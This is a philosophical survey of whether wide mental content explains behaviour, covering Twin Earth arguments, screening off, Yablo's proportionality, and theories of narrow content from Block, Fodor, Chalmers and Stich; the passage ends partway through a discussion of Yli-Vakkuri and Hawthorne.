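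5. So the difference between the thoughts does not count as a difference in causal power just because it makes the acts differ in this way.

A conceptual truth is one that the concepts themselves guarantee, such as that bachelors are unmarried. Fodor had already argued that sciences classify things by their causal powers, so if the twins' thoughts do not differ in causal power, a scientific psychology should count them as the same.

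Stich found a gap in the third step. Suppose water is President Bush's favourite drink. It is not a conceptual truth that thoughts about Bush's favourite drink lead to water-directed acts, because Bush might have preferred something else. Fodor's condition would therefore allow thoughts about Bush's favourite drink to differ in causal power from thoughts about twater, which Fodor did not want.

Fodor's solution was to look at how an act gets its further properties. Suppose water-directed acts happen to be concerned with Bush's favourite drink. Since Oscar's water-thoughts lead to water-directed acts, it is a conceptual truth that they will lead to acts with that further property. Fodor excluded properties that acts acquire in this way. Now suppose that thinking about topology gives people headaches, which are painful. It is not a conceptual truth that someone who thinks about topology will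 be in pain. The thought and the headache have an ordinary causal link, which passes the test. Baker notes that Fodor never wrote out the amended condition in full, so she had to reconstruct it.

### Beer, jade and planets

One possible objection to Fodor's test is that it excludes too much. It is also a conceptual truth that thoughts about water lead to acts directed at water and thoughts about beer to acts directed at beer, yet nobody doubts that a psychologist should distinguish these thoughts. Fodor's answer was that a difference might fail to be a difference in causal power for one effect and still be one for another. For example, wanting beer also sends people to different places from wanting water, and the concepts do not guarantee where anyone will go.

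But this answer again relies on how the twins move. The difference between wanting water and wanting beer passes the test because it has further effects. Fodor thought that the difference between the twins' desires has no further effects, because the twins move alike. He had granted that the twins do different things under intentional descriptions. To show that this does not matter, he has to assume that their behaviour is the same under every other description.

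Baker gives an example in which the twins' behaviour can be described differently. In English, "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and the cheaper nephrite. She imagines another community in which the same-sounding word applies only to jadeite. Two duplicates, one in each community, know the word but do not know that there are two minerals. Each goes on a quiz show, where the host asks her to identify a green stone, which in both cases is nephrite. Each says, "The stone is jade." The English speaker is right and wins the grand prize, while her twin is wrong and wins nothing.

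According to Baker, the two women's beliefs differ in content, which explains why one answer wins and the other loses. The connection is not a conceptual one, because in an ordinary conversation neither answer would have won anything. Because of the same difference, one audience cheers while the other groans, and only one woman can afford to retire. Baker replies to the objection that psychologists do not study winning answers by saying that they might, for instance when a bright child keeps giving wrong ones. She adds that Fodor meant his condition to apply to every science anyway.

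Baker's example shows that wide differences can have effects that Fodor did not consider, but it is less clear that the women's beliefs produce those effects. A quiz host judges what a contestant says. If the English speaker had been repeating a word she had overheard, without believing anything about the stone, she would still have won. She may therefore win because of what "jade" means in her community, which also helps to give her belief its content. To show that the belief itself matters, Baker would need a case in which its content makes a difference that the public meaning of the words does not.

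Baker's second criticism is that the cross-context test fails to do what Fodor wanted, which was to exclude wide content but not the property of being a planet. Imagine a planet orbiting a star and an exactly similar rock that other matter in the universe holds in an elliptical path. If we swap them, the rock becomes a planet and does everything the original planet did. On this reading of the test, being a planet makes no difference to a thing's causal powers. Baker also considers a looser reading, on which two things differ in causal power if there is any situation in which only one of them has a certain effect. Being a planet may then pass the test, but so does wide content, because the two answers about jade would have different effects in an international quiz with good translators. She finds that a third reading lets wide content through and excludes being a planet.

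She also thinks that three of Fodor's claims about planets cannot all be true. He held that causal powers supervene on a thing's microstructure, that being a planet gives a thing causal powers, and that two rocks with the same microstructure could differ in whether they are planets. When Baker put an earlier version of this charge to Fodor in a letter, he denied it but did not say which claim he would give up. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992), a short article in the journal Analysis, makes a similar complaint about the 1991 argument. It argues that Fodor relied on inconsistent readings of his condition, and that no single reading gives the results he wanted.

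### Movement or action

Individualists have a strong case if what we want to explain is movement. Psychologists can explain each movement by inner states and the stimulation of the senses, without mentioning water or arthritis. But they may not need beliefs and desires either, even narrow ones, because physiologists can hope to explain the same movements by nerves and muscles. Beliefs and desires are most useful for explaining what lifting a cup and kneeling at a stream have in common, which we can't do if we describe them only as movements.

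Rennard (2003), in *Narrow Content and Wide Psychology*, concludes that behaviour is a process that includes the mental states that cause a bodily movement, not just the movement itself. If he is right and those states are wide, the twins do not behave in the same way, and the argument from the replica fails at its first step. However, this account also invites Fodor's objection. If an act counts as drinking water partly because a desire for water caused it, then saying that the desire made it an act of that kind is hardly informative.

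Even if we want to explain action under its ordinary description, we may not need wide states to do so. An individualist can say that Oscar drinks water because he is in a certain narrow state and there is water in his glass. An externalist has to show that Oscar's wide desire explains something that this combination does not. That is possible only if facts about Oscar's lakes and neighbours can help explain what he does.

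## Can a fact outside the head help to explain what a person does?

There is a simple argument that it cannot. Let M be a movement, such as Oscar's reaching for a glass. Let N be his complete inner state just before he moves, and let W be a fact about his surroundings or history, such as that the liquid in his lakes is H2O. Once N is fixed, W makes no difference to how probable M is:

P(M given N and W) = P(M given N)

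An inner state N screens off an outside fact W from a movement M if, once we know N, also knowing W doesn't help us to predict M. Suppose that people from Naples are more likely than people from Oslo to drink their coffee standing up. Then knowing where a stranger grew up helps us to predict what he will do in a café. But if two people are in exactly the same inner state, down to the last neuron, knowing where each grew up doesn't help us to predict any difference in how they will move next.

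In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo calls this the threat from within, because inner states seem to displace beliefs and desires as explanations of behaviour. He quotes Jaegwon Kim, who asked how facts far from a person in space and time could help to explain what she is doing now. In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo says that the worry needs an answer even for behaviour that the twins share. Both twins reach out, so it is not enough to reply that only Oscar reaches for water.

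The formula is very probably true, because causes act locally, as even Burge accepts. But it still allows W to be a cause of M, provided that W works through N, because any cause that works through a later cause is screened off by that later cause. For example, when somebody presses a switch and a lamp lights, the current in the wire screens off the switch, but pressing the switch still causes the lamp to light.

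The screening-off argument also applies to narrow mental states. Once we know N, the complete state of Oscar's brain, we can't predict his movements any better by learning that he is thirsty or has some narrow belief. So an individualist who wants a psychology of beliefs, and not just a science of neurons, cannot say that whatever N screens off is irrelevant. The individualist needs some other reason to call wide states irrelevant.

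### Hearts, valves and genes

Burge argues that a science need not classify things by what is inside them just because causes act locally. In a 1989 paper that Crawford discusses, Burge imagines two organs that are exactly alike inside. One is a heart, which pumps blood, and the other pumps digestive waste. If a surgeon swapped them, each would do the other's work, so by Fodor's cross-context test they have the same causal powers and belong to one kind. But biologists would count them as two kinds, because they care about what an organ does in its normal surroundings. Burge complained that Fodor, with this test, treats every science as if it were physics.

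The opening formula applies to hearts too. The state of the muscle and the signals that reach it screen off the rest of the body from the next contraction. Physiologists still have reason to talk about hearts, because they want to explain how blood gets round the body as well as why a muscle contracts.

The philosopher Ron McClamrock collected similar cases from other sciences. Two stretches of DNA with the same chemical structure can be different genes if they lie at different places on the chromosomes. An engine's intake and exhaust valves may have the same structure but do different jobs. McClamrock concluded that whether two things have the same causal powers depends on what we classify them as. A molecule moved to a new position is still the same molecule, but it may no longer be the same gene. So anyone using the cross-context test has to say first which changes of context are allowed,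 and the answer varies from one science to another.

McClamrock also described a case in which wide states seem useful for prediction. Oscar and his twin each set out from a city called "Chicago" for a city called "Cleveland". Cleveland is to the east on Earth, but the city with that name on Twin Earth is to the west. Neither man knows where his Cleveland is, and their brains are still exactly alike. We can predict that Oscar will end up driving east and his twin west. The formula still holds at each junction, because road signs affect the men only through their eyes. But Oscar's inner state when he sets out does not screen off the position of Cleveland from the direction he will be driving an hour later.

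He gave a similar answer to Fodor's example of the two men who like "brisket". A man may believe that brisket is healthy, or impressive to serve, and rely on others to tell him which meat it is. How his community uses the word then helps to predict what he will buy at the deli.

An individualist can accept these predictions and still deny that they depend on wide content. They depend instead on where the city is now and what the shop now sells under that name. Suppose somebody moves the sleeping twin to Earth the night before the journey. He will follow the signs and drive east, although on Burge's view the city he wants to reach is on another planet. Wide content depends mostly on a person's past surroundings, and it predicts the journey only because most people still live in the same surroundings.

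Burge's examples show that a science may use relational kinds, but they don't show that wide contents are among the useful ones. Crawford complains that Burge never argues directly that the contents in his own and Putnam's cases affect what thoughts can do. Defenders of wide explanation need to explain how a wide property could be relevant even though an inner state screens it off.

### Dretske on wiring

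The American philosopher Fred Dretske looked for an answer in past events. He distinguished the triggering cause of an event from its structuring cause. When a visitor presses a button and a bell rings, the press is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the electrician's earlier wiring, which explains why pressing the button rings a bell rather than opening the garage.

Dretske thought that learning can connect an animal's inner state to a movement because of what that state indicates. A bird eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. Afterwards it avoids butterflies that look like monarchs, including the viceroy, which Dretske took to be edible. Seeing a viceroy produces an inner state that makes the bird turn away. The state has this effect because, when the bird was learning, the state indicated that a monarch was present. A fact about the bird's past surroundings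 therefore explains why the inner state now causes that movement.

This account is consistent with the formula because the bird's present state, including its wiring, screens off its history from its next movement. But Dretske explains how this state came to lead to this movement, which the formula assumes. His answer therefore succeeds by explaining something else, which a psychologist can reasonably want to explain.

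Dretske's account is less helpful with the twins. Oscar learned to reach for a glass when he was thirsty because the liquid inside had quenched his thirst before. XYZ would have quenched it just as well and produced the same wiring. His history matters, but the relevant part seems to be that the liquid was drinkable, which is equally true on Twin Earth. A replica of the bird made this morning also poses a problem, because it would have the bird's wiring without having learned anything. On Dretske's account, it would turn away from the butterfly, but not because of anything it believed.

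*It Is What You Think* objects that Dretske, like some others who defend the importance of content, implicitly grants that causal powers supervene on what is inside the head. According to the paper, thinking is an activity embedded in the world, and this concedes too much.

### Jackson and Pettit on ensuring a cause

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit thought that a property can help to explain an effect without producing it. In one of their examples, a closed glass flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A group of molecules breaks the glass by hitting a weak spot. If those molecules had missed, others would have broken it, because in boiling water some are almost bound to strike hard enough. The boiling ensures that some such cause is present. Jackson and Pettit called this a program explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures that certain things will happen in the machine,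 while the circuits produce them.

Once we know about the collision, knowing that the water was boiling doesn't change the probability of a crack. The collision screens off the boiling, just as Oscar's inner state screens off facts about his lakes. But the boiling is still relevant, because we can infer from it that the flask would have cracked even without that collision. So a property can be screened off and still explain something. In the same way, Oscar's desire for water may ensure that he is in some inner state or other that will make him reach for the glass.

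Kim objected that properties of this sort are causally idle and only give us information about the real causes, which lie at the lower level. This is not a problem for someone who thinks that explanations exist to give such information. A more specific difficulty is that if Oscar's desire for water ensures that he will reach out, so does whatever he shares with his twin, since the twin reaches out too. A program explanation could therefore mention a narrow state just as well as a wide one. To favour the wide state, we need some way to choose between two properties that would each ensure the movement.

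### Yablo on fit

Yablo offers a way to choose between explanations. He thinks a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should include enough to bring about the effect and nothing unnecessary. The usual example is a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If the pigeon pecks at a scarlet patch, "because the patch was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. "Because the patch was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon would not have pecked at blue. The best explanation is that the patch was red.

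The principle that an explanation should leave out unneeded detail helps with the problem about brains. Suppose you have a headache and wince. You would still have winced if a slightly different pattern of neurons had underlain the same pain, so the pain explains the wince better than the exact brain state does. But the principle also seems to count against wide states. Oscar would still have reached out if he had been in the same inner state without wanting water, so his desire for water appears to include an unneeded detail.

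Yablo replies that proportionality rules out a cause only if one of the cause's own parts screens it off. One thing screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred with the first and without the second. He means "part" in a logical sense, in which being red is a part of being red and round. He calls a wide state thick if removing everything that concerns the outside world would leave a complete inner state that could be the cause, and he admits that thick states may be screened off by their inner parts. But a state is thin if it specifies so little about what is going on inside that no such part would be left.

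Yablo's example is that he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. He might believe this because he has seen a street sign, recognised a bridge or heard an announcement, and he would be anxious in each case. An inner state with the content that he is in a place of wine, baguettes and unfiltered cigarettes covers only some of these cases. Yablo thinks there are too many ways of believing oneself to be in Paris for any natural inner description to cover them all. Their common feature is that they all concern Paris.

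An opponent who wanted to exclude thin states would have to say that no rival of any kind may screen off a cause, and that a cause must screen off all its rivals. Yablo calls this superproportionality and thinks that hardly anything would satisfy it. Suppose there is an even chance that a candidate cause would have been enough without any given rival. Each of two candidates then has one chance in four of screening off the other. At most one candidate can screen off all its rivals, so the chance that none of *n* candidates does so is 1 − *n*(1/4)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. This is 50 per cent for two candidates, 81 per cent for three and 98 per cent for five. (Yablo gives 56 and 82 per cent for two and three, because he treats the candidates' chances as independent.) The even odds are an arbitrary assumption, as he more or less admits, but they show how easily such a strict rule could leave an effect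 without a cause.

Yablo accepts the formula but rejects the rule that would turn it into an objection to wide explanation. He can then compare a wide state with the best inner state that anyone can find, and the result may vary from case to case. The belief about Paris does not fit its effect perfectly, since a duplicate of Yablo in a Twin Paris would be anxious too, without believing that he was in Paris. The belief is still the better explanation if every inner description fits worse, but only then.

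Water is a harder case than Paris because most people think of it in much the same way, as the clear liquid that comes out of taps, whereas they recognise Paris in countless ways. Burge held that a hope for water includes a way of thinking of the liquid. If he is right, and a psychologist could separate that way of thinking from the liquid itself, the hope would be thick and open to the objection that Yablo concedes.

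### Which outside facts matter?

Crawford takes a position between Burge and Fodor. He thinks that relations to the world do affect what people do, but that the relations in the Twin Earth cases are of the wrong kind. Fodor had allowed that being a planet affects how a lump of rock moves. Crawford points out that it makes no difference whether the planet orbits our sun or an exactly similar star, because the Earth would travel in the same ellipse around either. Astronomers therefore state their laws in terms of masses and distances, without naming the sun.

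Crawford compares this with Roxanne, a devoted fan who sees Elvis Presley and asks for his autograph. She would have asked an equally convincing double, because only her relation to somebody who looks like Elvis matters. Likewise, if we secretly swapped Oscar's glass of water for his twin's, both men would still drink. Crawford therefore expects the laws of psychology to mention only features that people can detect. One such law, roughly, is that someone who sees a watery-looking liquid will come to believe that it is called "water". Oscar and his twin both fall under this law, and so would two thirsty people with quite different brains. For this reason, Crawford counts the twins as one psychological kind and sees no need for Fodor's claim that causal powers supervene on the brain.

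He also answers the opening worry. Oscar could have been in the same inner state with no liquid in front of him, if he had been hallucinating, and he would still have reached out. But if there had been no liquid, he would not have hallucinated one, and he would have kept his hands on the table. In the formula, W changes while N is held fixed, whereas in ordinary life removing the glass would have changed N as well. In this sense a fact outside Oscar's head makes a difference to what he does, although it makes no difference whether the liquid is H2O or XYZ.

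Braun, in *Content and Psychological Explanation*, takes the opposite view, that people whose thoughts differ in content also differ psychologically. Extending Roxanne's case gives this some support. She might throw away the double's autograph once she learned who he was. Crawford could treat the news as one more thing she detects. But to explain why it matters to her, we have to say that she wanted only Elvis's autograph. That leaves open whether this desire is wide or whether her twin shares it.

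Gaukroger (2016), in *Why Broad Content Can’t Influence Behaviour*, defends the argument against wide states by treating it as an experiment. Changing someone's inner state while keeping its relations to the world the same can change behaviour, but changing the relations while keeping the inner state and present circumstances the same never does. She concludes that only the inner properties cause behaviour.

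Burge had offered a counterexample in which Oscar and his twin are on a spaceship that carries equal amounts of H2O and XYZ. Chloe, who serves the drinks, knows where each man grew up. When they ask for "water" in the same tone of voice, she brings Oscar H2O and his twin XYZ, so the same sounds have different effects in what seems to be the same situation. Gaukroger replies that the situation is not the same, because Chloe has different beliefs about the two men. She learned where they had lived and worked out what they meant, so their histories, not their thoughts, led her to treat them differently. If they swapped seats without her noticing, each would get the other's drink.

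This is a good reply, because the men's upbringing explains both what they want and what Chloe believes, much as a cold front explains both a falling barometer and the rain. Gaukroger adds that if Chloe hated people from Twin Earth and punched the twin when he asked for a drink, Burge would have to count being punched as an effect of thinking about XYZ. This second argument is less convincing, because thoughts do sometimes have odd effects on people who find out about them.

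A case from Gareth Evans seems more awkward for Gaukroger. Two men in the same inner state each think "my cat is in this room", but they search different rooms. She answers that the two men differ in where they are now. The content of Oscar's thoughts about water depends instead on his history, which he takes with him when he moves, so the experiment can still test it.

She also claims that wide states are worse for prediction. If we know only that a man grew up with XYZ and wants twater, we may predict that he will drink XYZ, and we will be wrong if somebody has moved him to Earth. His inner state alone lets us predict that he will drink whatever watery liquid he finds. If we also know his surroundings, we can predict which liquid that will be, and knowing his history doesn't improve the prediction.

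The comparison is slightly unfair to the externalist, who need not make the bad prediction. He can say that the man wants twater, mistakes the liquid in front of him for twater and will therefore drink it. Given the same information about the surroundings, both sides make the same prediction. The externalist also has a practical advantage, because we often know where people live and what they talk about, but never know their complete inner state.

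Gaukroger's conclusion is more limited than Fodor's. She says she does not believe his arguments about how psychology should classify states, and is concerned only with what causes behaviour. Burge could agree with her about causes and still classify hearts and beliefs by their relations to other things.

Both sides can therefore accept the opening formula. Individualists have good evidence that the difference between water and twater adds nothing to an explanation that already includes a person's complete inner state and present surroundings. But a complete inner state is far too specific for thirsty people to share, so by Yablo's standard it is a poor candidate for the cause of their drinking. To replace wide beliefs, an individualist needs an inner state that is as general as a belief and that twins share. To explain behaviour as beliefs do, that state must also represent something, and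 it is not obvious what it could represent.

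## Is there a narrow kind of content that explains behaviour?

Some behaviour is hard to explain by wide content even when nobody has a twin. In 1979 Saul Kripke described a Frenchman, Pierre, who grows up with a belief he expresses by saying "Londres est jolie". Pierre later moves to England and learns English from the people around him, without translating it into French. He comes to believe that the city his neighbours call London is not pretty, and he never realises that Londres and London are the same city.

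If we go by wide content, Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that it is not. These beliefs contradict each other, but Pierre is not irrational, because he could not discover the contradiction just by thinking. Now suppose his mother offers him a painting of Londres and a neighbour offers him a painting of London. He will probably accept his mother's offer and refuse his neighbour's. We can't predict or explain this if all we know is that he believes London to be both pretty and not pretty.

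Kripke proposed no solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a natural solution is that the thought Pierre accepts in French and the thought he rejects in English have the same wide content but different narrow contents.

### Finer or narrower?

An externalist can also separate Pierre's thoughts by adapting Frege's distinction between what a word refers to and its sense, which is the way it presents that thing. "Venus" and "the Evening Star" refer to one planet but differ in sense, because a rational person could believe that Venus has set and deny that the Evening Star has. According to Carruthers's *Content for psychology*, Gareth Evans and John McDowell adapted this idea by holding that a thought about a particular thing involves both the thing and a way of thinking of it, and that the way of thinking could not exist without the thing. On this view, Pierre's thoughts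 are different because he has two ways of thinking of London. Both thoughts are still wide, because he could have had neither way of thinking if there had been no London.

Robert Stalnaker, an American philosopher who doubts that narrow content is useful, agreed that we need to describe the world as Pierre takes it to be, but saw no reason for that description to leave out Pierre's relations to his surroundings.

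Pierre's case therefore shows that psychologists need to distinguish beliefs more finely than the sentence "London is pretty" does, but not that they need narrow content. An internalist could add that Pierre might have a twin for whom Londres and London are two different cities, and that this twin would choose the same painting. But this repeats the twin argument about Oscar, so it will not persuade anyone who rejected that argument.

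Segal goes further by arguing from concepts of things that do not exist. There are no ghosts, and there was never any phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. But a man who thinks there is a ghost in his cellar will stay out of the cellar. The content of his belief cannot depend on the hidden nature of ghosts in the way that the content of Oscar's seems to depend on the hidden nature of water. People also reason and act in the same way whether or not the kind of thing they are thinking about exists. Segal therefore suspects that narrow content explains their behaviour in both cases.

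This does not quite follow, because content can depend on other people as well as on hidden natures. One village might use "ghost" only for spirits of the dead, and another for spirits of every sort. A child in the first village who half understands the word might have a twin in the second. By Burge's reasoning about arthritis, the two children have different beliefs, although neither village has any ghosts.

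Hallucinations are harder for externalists. Suppose that a man hallucinates a cat, thinks "That cat is lost" and goes to look for its owner. Evans and McDowell would have to say that he only seems to himself to have had a thought about a particular cat, since there was no cat to think about. If he did have such a thought, it should be possible to say what it was. Carruthers considers three suggestions:

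- He thinks that the cat in his office is lost. But he might forget where he is, or believe that there are two cats in the office.
- He thinks that the cat over there is lost. But in a hall of mirrors he might wonder whether that cat is really over there.
- He thinks that the cat causing these experiences is lost. But a young child can think "That cat is lost" without having the concept of an experience.

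Some philosophers conclude that narrow content does not exist. Carruthers replies that they assume a thought has content only if someone can state that content in a clause beginning with "that". Several theories of narrow content do without this assumption.

### Descriptions

The most obvious theory is that narrow content is a description. Oscar may think of water as the clear, colourless, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here. His twin can think of XYZ under the same description, since "around here" refers to a different place for each of them. The theory would explain why both men lower their buckets. It also deals easily with Pierre, who may think of Londres as the city his schoolbooks praised and of London as the city where he lives.

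But the words in the description may have wide contents too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a twin whose community uses "liquid" for very finely grained solids. We could replace "liquid" with another description, but the same problem may arise for its words. If Burge's argument applies as widely as he thought, we may never reach a description made entirely of narrow terms.

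The encyclopedia suggests that we could treat narrowness as a matter of degree, so that a content is narrower the stranger a duplicate's surroundings would have to be for the duplicate to lack it. This would be good enough for most psychologists, who need a content that Oscar shares with his twin but don't need him to share it with every imaginable duplicate. But it gives up the claim that what is inside a person is enough to determine the content.

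### Role in reasoning

The philosopher Ned Block proposed in 1986 that the narrow content of a mental state is its role in a person's thinking. That role includes how the senses produce the state, which conclusions the person draws from it and how it helps cause behaviour.

The idea is clearest for logical words. Suppose that a person's mental language contains a symbol "\*", and that she tends to reason as follows:

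- If she believes P and believes Q, she comes to believe P\*Q.
- If she believes P\*Q, she comes to believe P.
- If she believes P\*Q, she comes to believe Q.

We can reasonably conclude that "\*" means "and". We didn't need to know anything about her surroundings, and any twin of hers would use the symbol in the same way. The theory can also account for Pierre's two ways of thinking of London and the man's fear of ghosts, since these have different effects on what they infer and do.

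It is less clear how the theory applies to a word like "water". People draw countless conclusions from their beliefs about water, and no short list of them settles what the word means. If every conclusion counts, then learning one new fact about water changes the content of all one's thoughts about it, and about rain, fish and tea. Philosophers call this holism. It is a serious problem for explaining behaviour, because no two people believe all the same things, so no two people except Twin Earth twins would share a content. A psychological law about people who think there is water in the glass could then not apply to any two people who weren't twins.

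Another difficulty is that a role does not seem to represent anything about the world. The role of Oscar's thought helps determine what he believes, but to tell what would make the belief true, we also need to know which liquid is in his lakes. Block himself asked whether narrow content is really content, and left the question open.

### From surroundings to contents

Narrow content was meant to yield a belief about H2O on Earth and a belief about XYZ on Twin Earth. Stephen White in 1982 and Fodor in *Psychosemantics* started from this role and identified narrow content with a mathematical function. For each environment a thinker might be in, the function gives the one wide content that his thought would have there.

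The surroundings must include the place where he acquired his concepts, since wide content depends mostly on the past.

Fodor admitted that we cannot use an English sentence to say what a narrow content is, because English sentences have wide contents. We can only "sneak up on" it by mentioning a sentence such as "Water is wet". Critics objected that psychologists could hardly state laws about contents that nobody can express. In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) thought that Fodor had a better answer available. They proposed a bracketed phrase that is exactly as clear as the ordinary one: a person believes [water is wet] if he believes that water is wet or is a twin of somebody who does.

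The bracket notation has an odd result, which Stich accepts. Southern Sam knows that pots are usually made of aluminium, but knows little else about the metal. His twin, Northern Sam, lives where pots are usually made of molybdenum and people call that metal "aluminium". Each man believes both [pots are usually made of aluminium] and [pots are usually made of molybdenum]. This is harmless, since the brackets are meant to group the twins together.

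The brackets also group people who think quite differently, which is a worse problem. Oscar and an expert chemist both believe that water is wet, so both believe [water is wet]. But the chemist thinks of water as H2O, and her twin on Twin Earth would have false beliefs about what fills the lakes there. Pierre would get the same bracketed belief whether he thought of the city as Londres or as London. The notation makes narrow content easy to state but loses the distinctions that made it attractive.

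Carruthers makes a similar objection to Fodor's function. Someone who does not know what Pavarotti looks like may see him on television and agree that "that man is fat" while denying that Pavarotti is fat. Fodor's theory does not allow for different ways of thinking of the same man, so Carruthers argues that it fails to distinguish the two thoughts. Fodor could reply that the two thoughts would have different wide contents in other surroundings, for instance if the man on television were an impostor. But to work this out, we need to know what inside the viewer connects one thought with the name and the other with the screen. Fodor said very little about this, partly because he feared holism.

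The function is also neither true nor false. If Oscar and his twin each think "Lake Superior is full of water", and Lake Superior is full of XYZ, the twin's thought is true and Oscar's is false, although both have the same narrow content. Fodor accepted that narrow content is true or false only relative to surroundings. Manfredi (1993) examines the two most plausible accounts of narrow content in Fodor's work and argues that neither can both match the causal powers of mental states and determine their wide contents.

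### The beaker

There is a way to get truth and falsity back. Suppose that Oscar looks at a beaker of colourless liquid and thinks "That beaker contains water". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three situations he might be in, without any difference inside him:

1. He learned the word "water" where the lakes contain XYZ, and the beaker contains XYZ.
2. He learned the word where the lakes contain H2O, and the beaker contains H2O.
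3. He learned the word where the lakes contain H2O, and the beaker contains sulphuric acid.

Each row of the table takes the content that his thought has in one situation and gives its truth value in all three.

| Where Oscar has the thought | True if the beaker contains XYZ, as in 1? | True if it contains H2O, as in 2? | True if it contains acid, as in 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | **True** | False | False |
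| Situation 2 | False | **True** | False |
| Situation 3 | False | True | **False** |

Each row gives a wide content. In situation 1, Oscar thinks that the beaker contains XYZ, which is true only in the first column. In situations 2 and 3, he thinks it contains H2O, so those two rows are identical. The whole table, extended to every possible situation, is Fodor's function.

The diagonal, in bold, gives the truth value of the thought in the situation where Oscar has it. Its values are true, true, false, a pattern that no row has. Roughly, it is the proposition that the beaker holds the same stuff as the lakes where Oscar learned the word. Oscar knows no chemistry, so he cannot tell which row he is in, but he understands that his thought is true if the beaker and the lakes hold the same stuff and false otherwise. Stalnaker introduced this diagonal proposition for another purpose, and it seems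 to describe Oscar's state of mind better than any of the rows. Unlike Fodor's function, it is true in some situations and false in others.

The diagonal proposition still draws one distinction that makes no difference to what Oscar does. In a fourth situation, he learned the word on Earth, but somebody has filled the beaker with XYZ. His thought is false, although he will drink the XYZ and it will quench his thirst.

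Block and Stalnaker raised a more basic problem. To draw up the table, we imagine Oscar having the same thought in different situations, so we have to know what counts as the same thought. Suppose his thought that water is wet is a sentence in a mental language. If we keep only the form of the sentence, we have to include situations in which it means that dogs have fur. The diagonal proposition would then be true in such a situation if dogs had fur, even if nothing was wet. If we also keep the sentence's wide content, we exclude Twin Earth. If we keep its narrow content instead, we get the right situations, but narrow content is what we were trying to define.

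The diagonal also has no value for any universe where the thought does not occur. For example, the thought that somebody is thinking should be false in a lifeless universe, but the table has no row for that universe because nobody there has the thought.

### Scenarios

The philosopher David Chalmers avoids this second difficulty. He starts from scenarios, which are complete ways the world might be, for all anyone could tell without relying on experience. Each scenario also specifies which individual in it is the thinker and what time is the present. The narrow content of a thought is the set of scenarios in which the thought is true, if we suppose that the scenario is how things actually are.

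For example, suppose it turns out that the liquid in our lakes has always been XYZ. We would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water. So "The lakes contain water" is true in scenarios like Earth and in scenarios like Twin Earth, while "Water is H2O" is true only in those like Earth. But if the lakes are in fact full of H2O, then on Putnam's view they would not have contained water had they been full of XYZ instead. Chalmers thinks that wide content depends on what would have been true if things had been different, and narrow content on what we should conclude if a scenario turned out to be actual.

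This theory explains well why Pierre is not irrational. Both of his beliefs are true in some scenarios where Londres and London are two cities and only Londres is pretty, so their narrow contents do not conflict. The theory also gives thoughts truth conditions, and it allows a thought to be true in a scenario where the thought does not occur.

To apply Chalmers's account, we must describe scenarios without using words like "water", whose contents are wide. Chalmers excludes most names, words for natural kinds and words whose meaning the speaker leaves to experts. The remaining vocabulary may not be rich enough to describe a whole world. The theory of descriptions faced the same difficulty, though here it concerns the theorist's language rather than Oscar's thoughts.

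Sets of scenarios may also be too coarse for psychology. "Two and two make four" and "There is no greatest prime number" are both true in every scenario, so they have the same narrow content unless Chalmers adds further structure. But Jones wrote the answer about primes in his exam because he believed there is no greatest prime, not because he believed that two and two make four.

Finally, the theory is hard to apply to animals. A thirsty dog goes to its bowl because of what it wants and expects, but it cannot consider what to conclude if its lakes turned out to contain XYZ. In 1982, Daniel Dennett proposed a theory that would cover dogs, in which the narrow content of a creature's whole state of mind is the set of worlds to which the creature is ideally suited. But a baby that jerks its hand away from a hot stove is well suited to a world where heat does damage, without believing that heat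 does damage. And someone who believes that a murderer is after him would still do best in a world without the murderer. Dennett's theory also gives no content to individual beliefs, and we need such content to explain individual actions.

### Cats and syntax

In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (1991), Stich accepted that narrow content can be stated but argued that psychologists have no use for it. He granted Fodor that thinking is computation on the form of inner sentences. Psychologists could then classify brain states by what Stich called fat syntax, which puts two states in the same type if they have much the same causal connections with the senses, with behaviour and with other brain states. Fat syntax, like narrow content, is the same in twins, but it does not represent anything.

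Stich compared himself with Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind. If a trusted friend told each of them that there was a fat cat in the room, they would both believe it. They would have the same wide belief, so by the bracket test they would have the same narrow one. But Stich, unlike Keller, would also form the belief if he saw the cat or heard it miaow, so their states differ in fat syntax. People who reason well and people who reason badly also differ in syntax, though they can believe the same things. If mental processes are syntactic, many of the true laws about how the mind works will involve differences that narrow content leaves out.

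Kenneth Taylor pointed out to Stich that Fodor's function might distinguish Keller's belief from Stich's, because the two might have different wide contents in some surroundings. Stich replied that the function would then probably distinguish other people's beliefs too, so that only twins would share a narrow content.

He also argued that our everyday judgements about content are unstable. Depending on the context in which we ask, a competent speaker can say that someone clearly has a certain belief or that they clearly don't. We define narrow content by starting from wide content, so it has the same fault.

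Fodor set three conditions for saving common-sense psychology. The states in a scientific theory should be true or false, they should have causal powers, and most everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires should be true of them. Stich concluded that Fodor's defence failed because the states of a computational psychology meet only the condition about causal powers. Egan also thinks that computational theories need no narrow content, though for other reasons.

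Stich's example can also support the other side, however. Suppose a visitor is allergic to cats, and Keller and Stich each warn him. Both do so because they believe there is a cat in the room. Fat syntax is too fine-grained to capture this shared explanation. As Fodor said about tall parents and their genes, a law need not use the same terms as a description of the mechanism behind it. So the difference in syntax does not rule out useful laws about content. But the example gives no reason to prefer narrow content to wide, since Keller and Stich share both.

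### Mirror Man

The most sustained attack on narrow content is Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne's book *Narrow Content* (2018). In their summary of the book, *Précis of narrow content* (2020), they point out that it is easy to assign contents to thoughts in a way that treats twins alike. For example, we could assign the same content to every thought. The question is whether any such assignment is useful. A reasonable minimum is that the content of a thought, together with the circumstances in which the thought occurs, should determine whether it is true.

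They then ask what those circumstances must include. Suppose a man and his twin sit in identical offices in the same world, and each thinks "I am in room 250". One is right, but the other is wrong because he is in room 251. Their thoughts have the same narrow content, so truth must also depend on who is thinking. They also consider Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats itself exactly. She can have the same thought in two cycles and be right only once, so truth must depend on the time as well.

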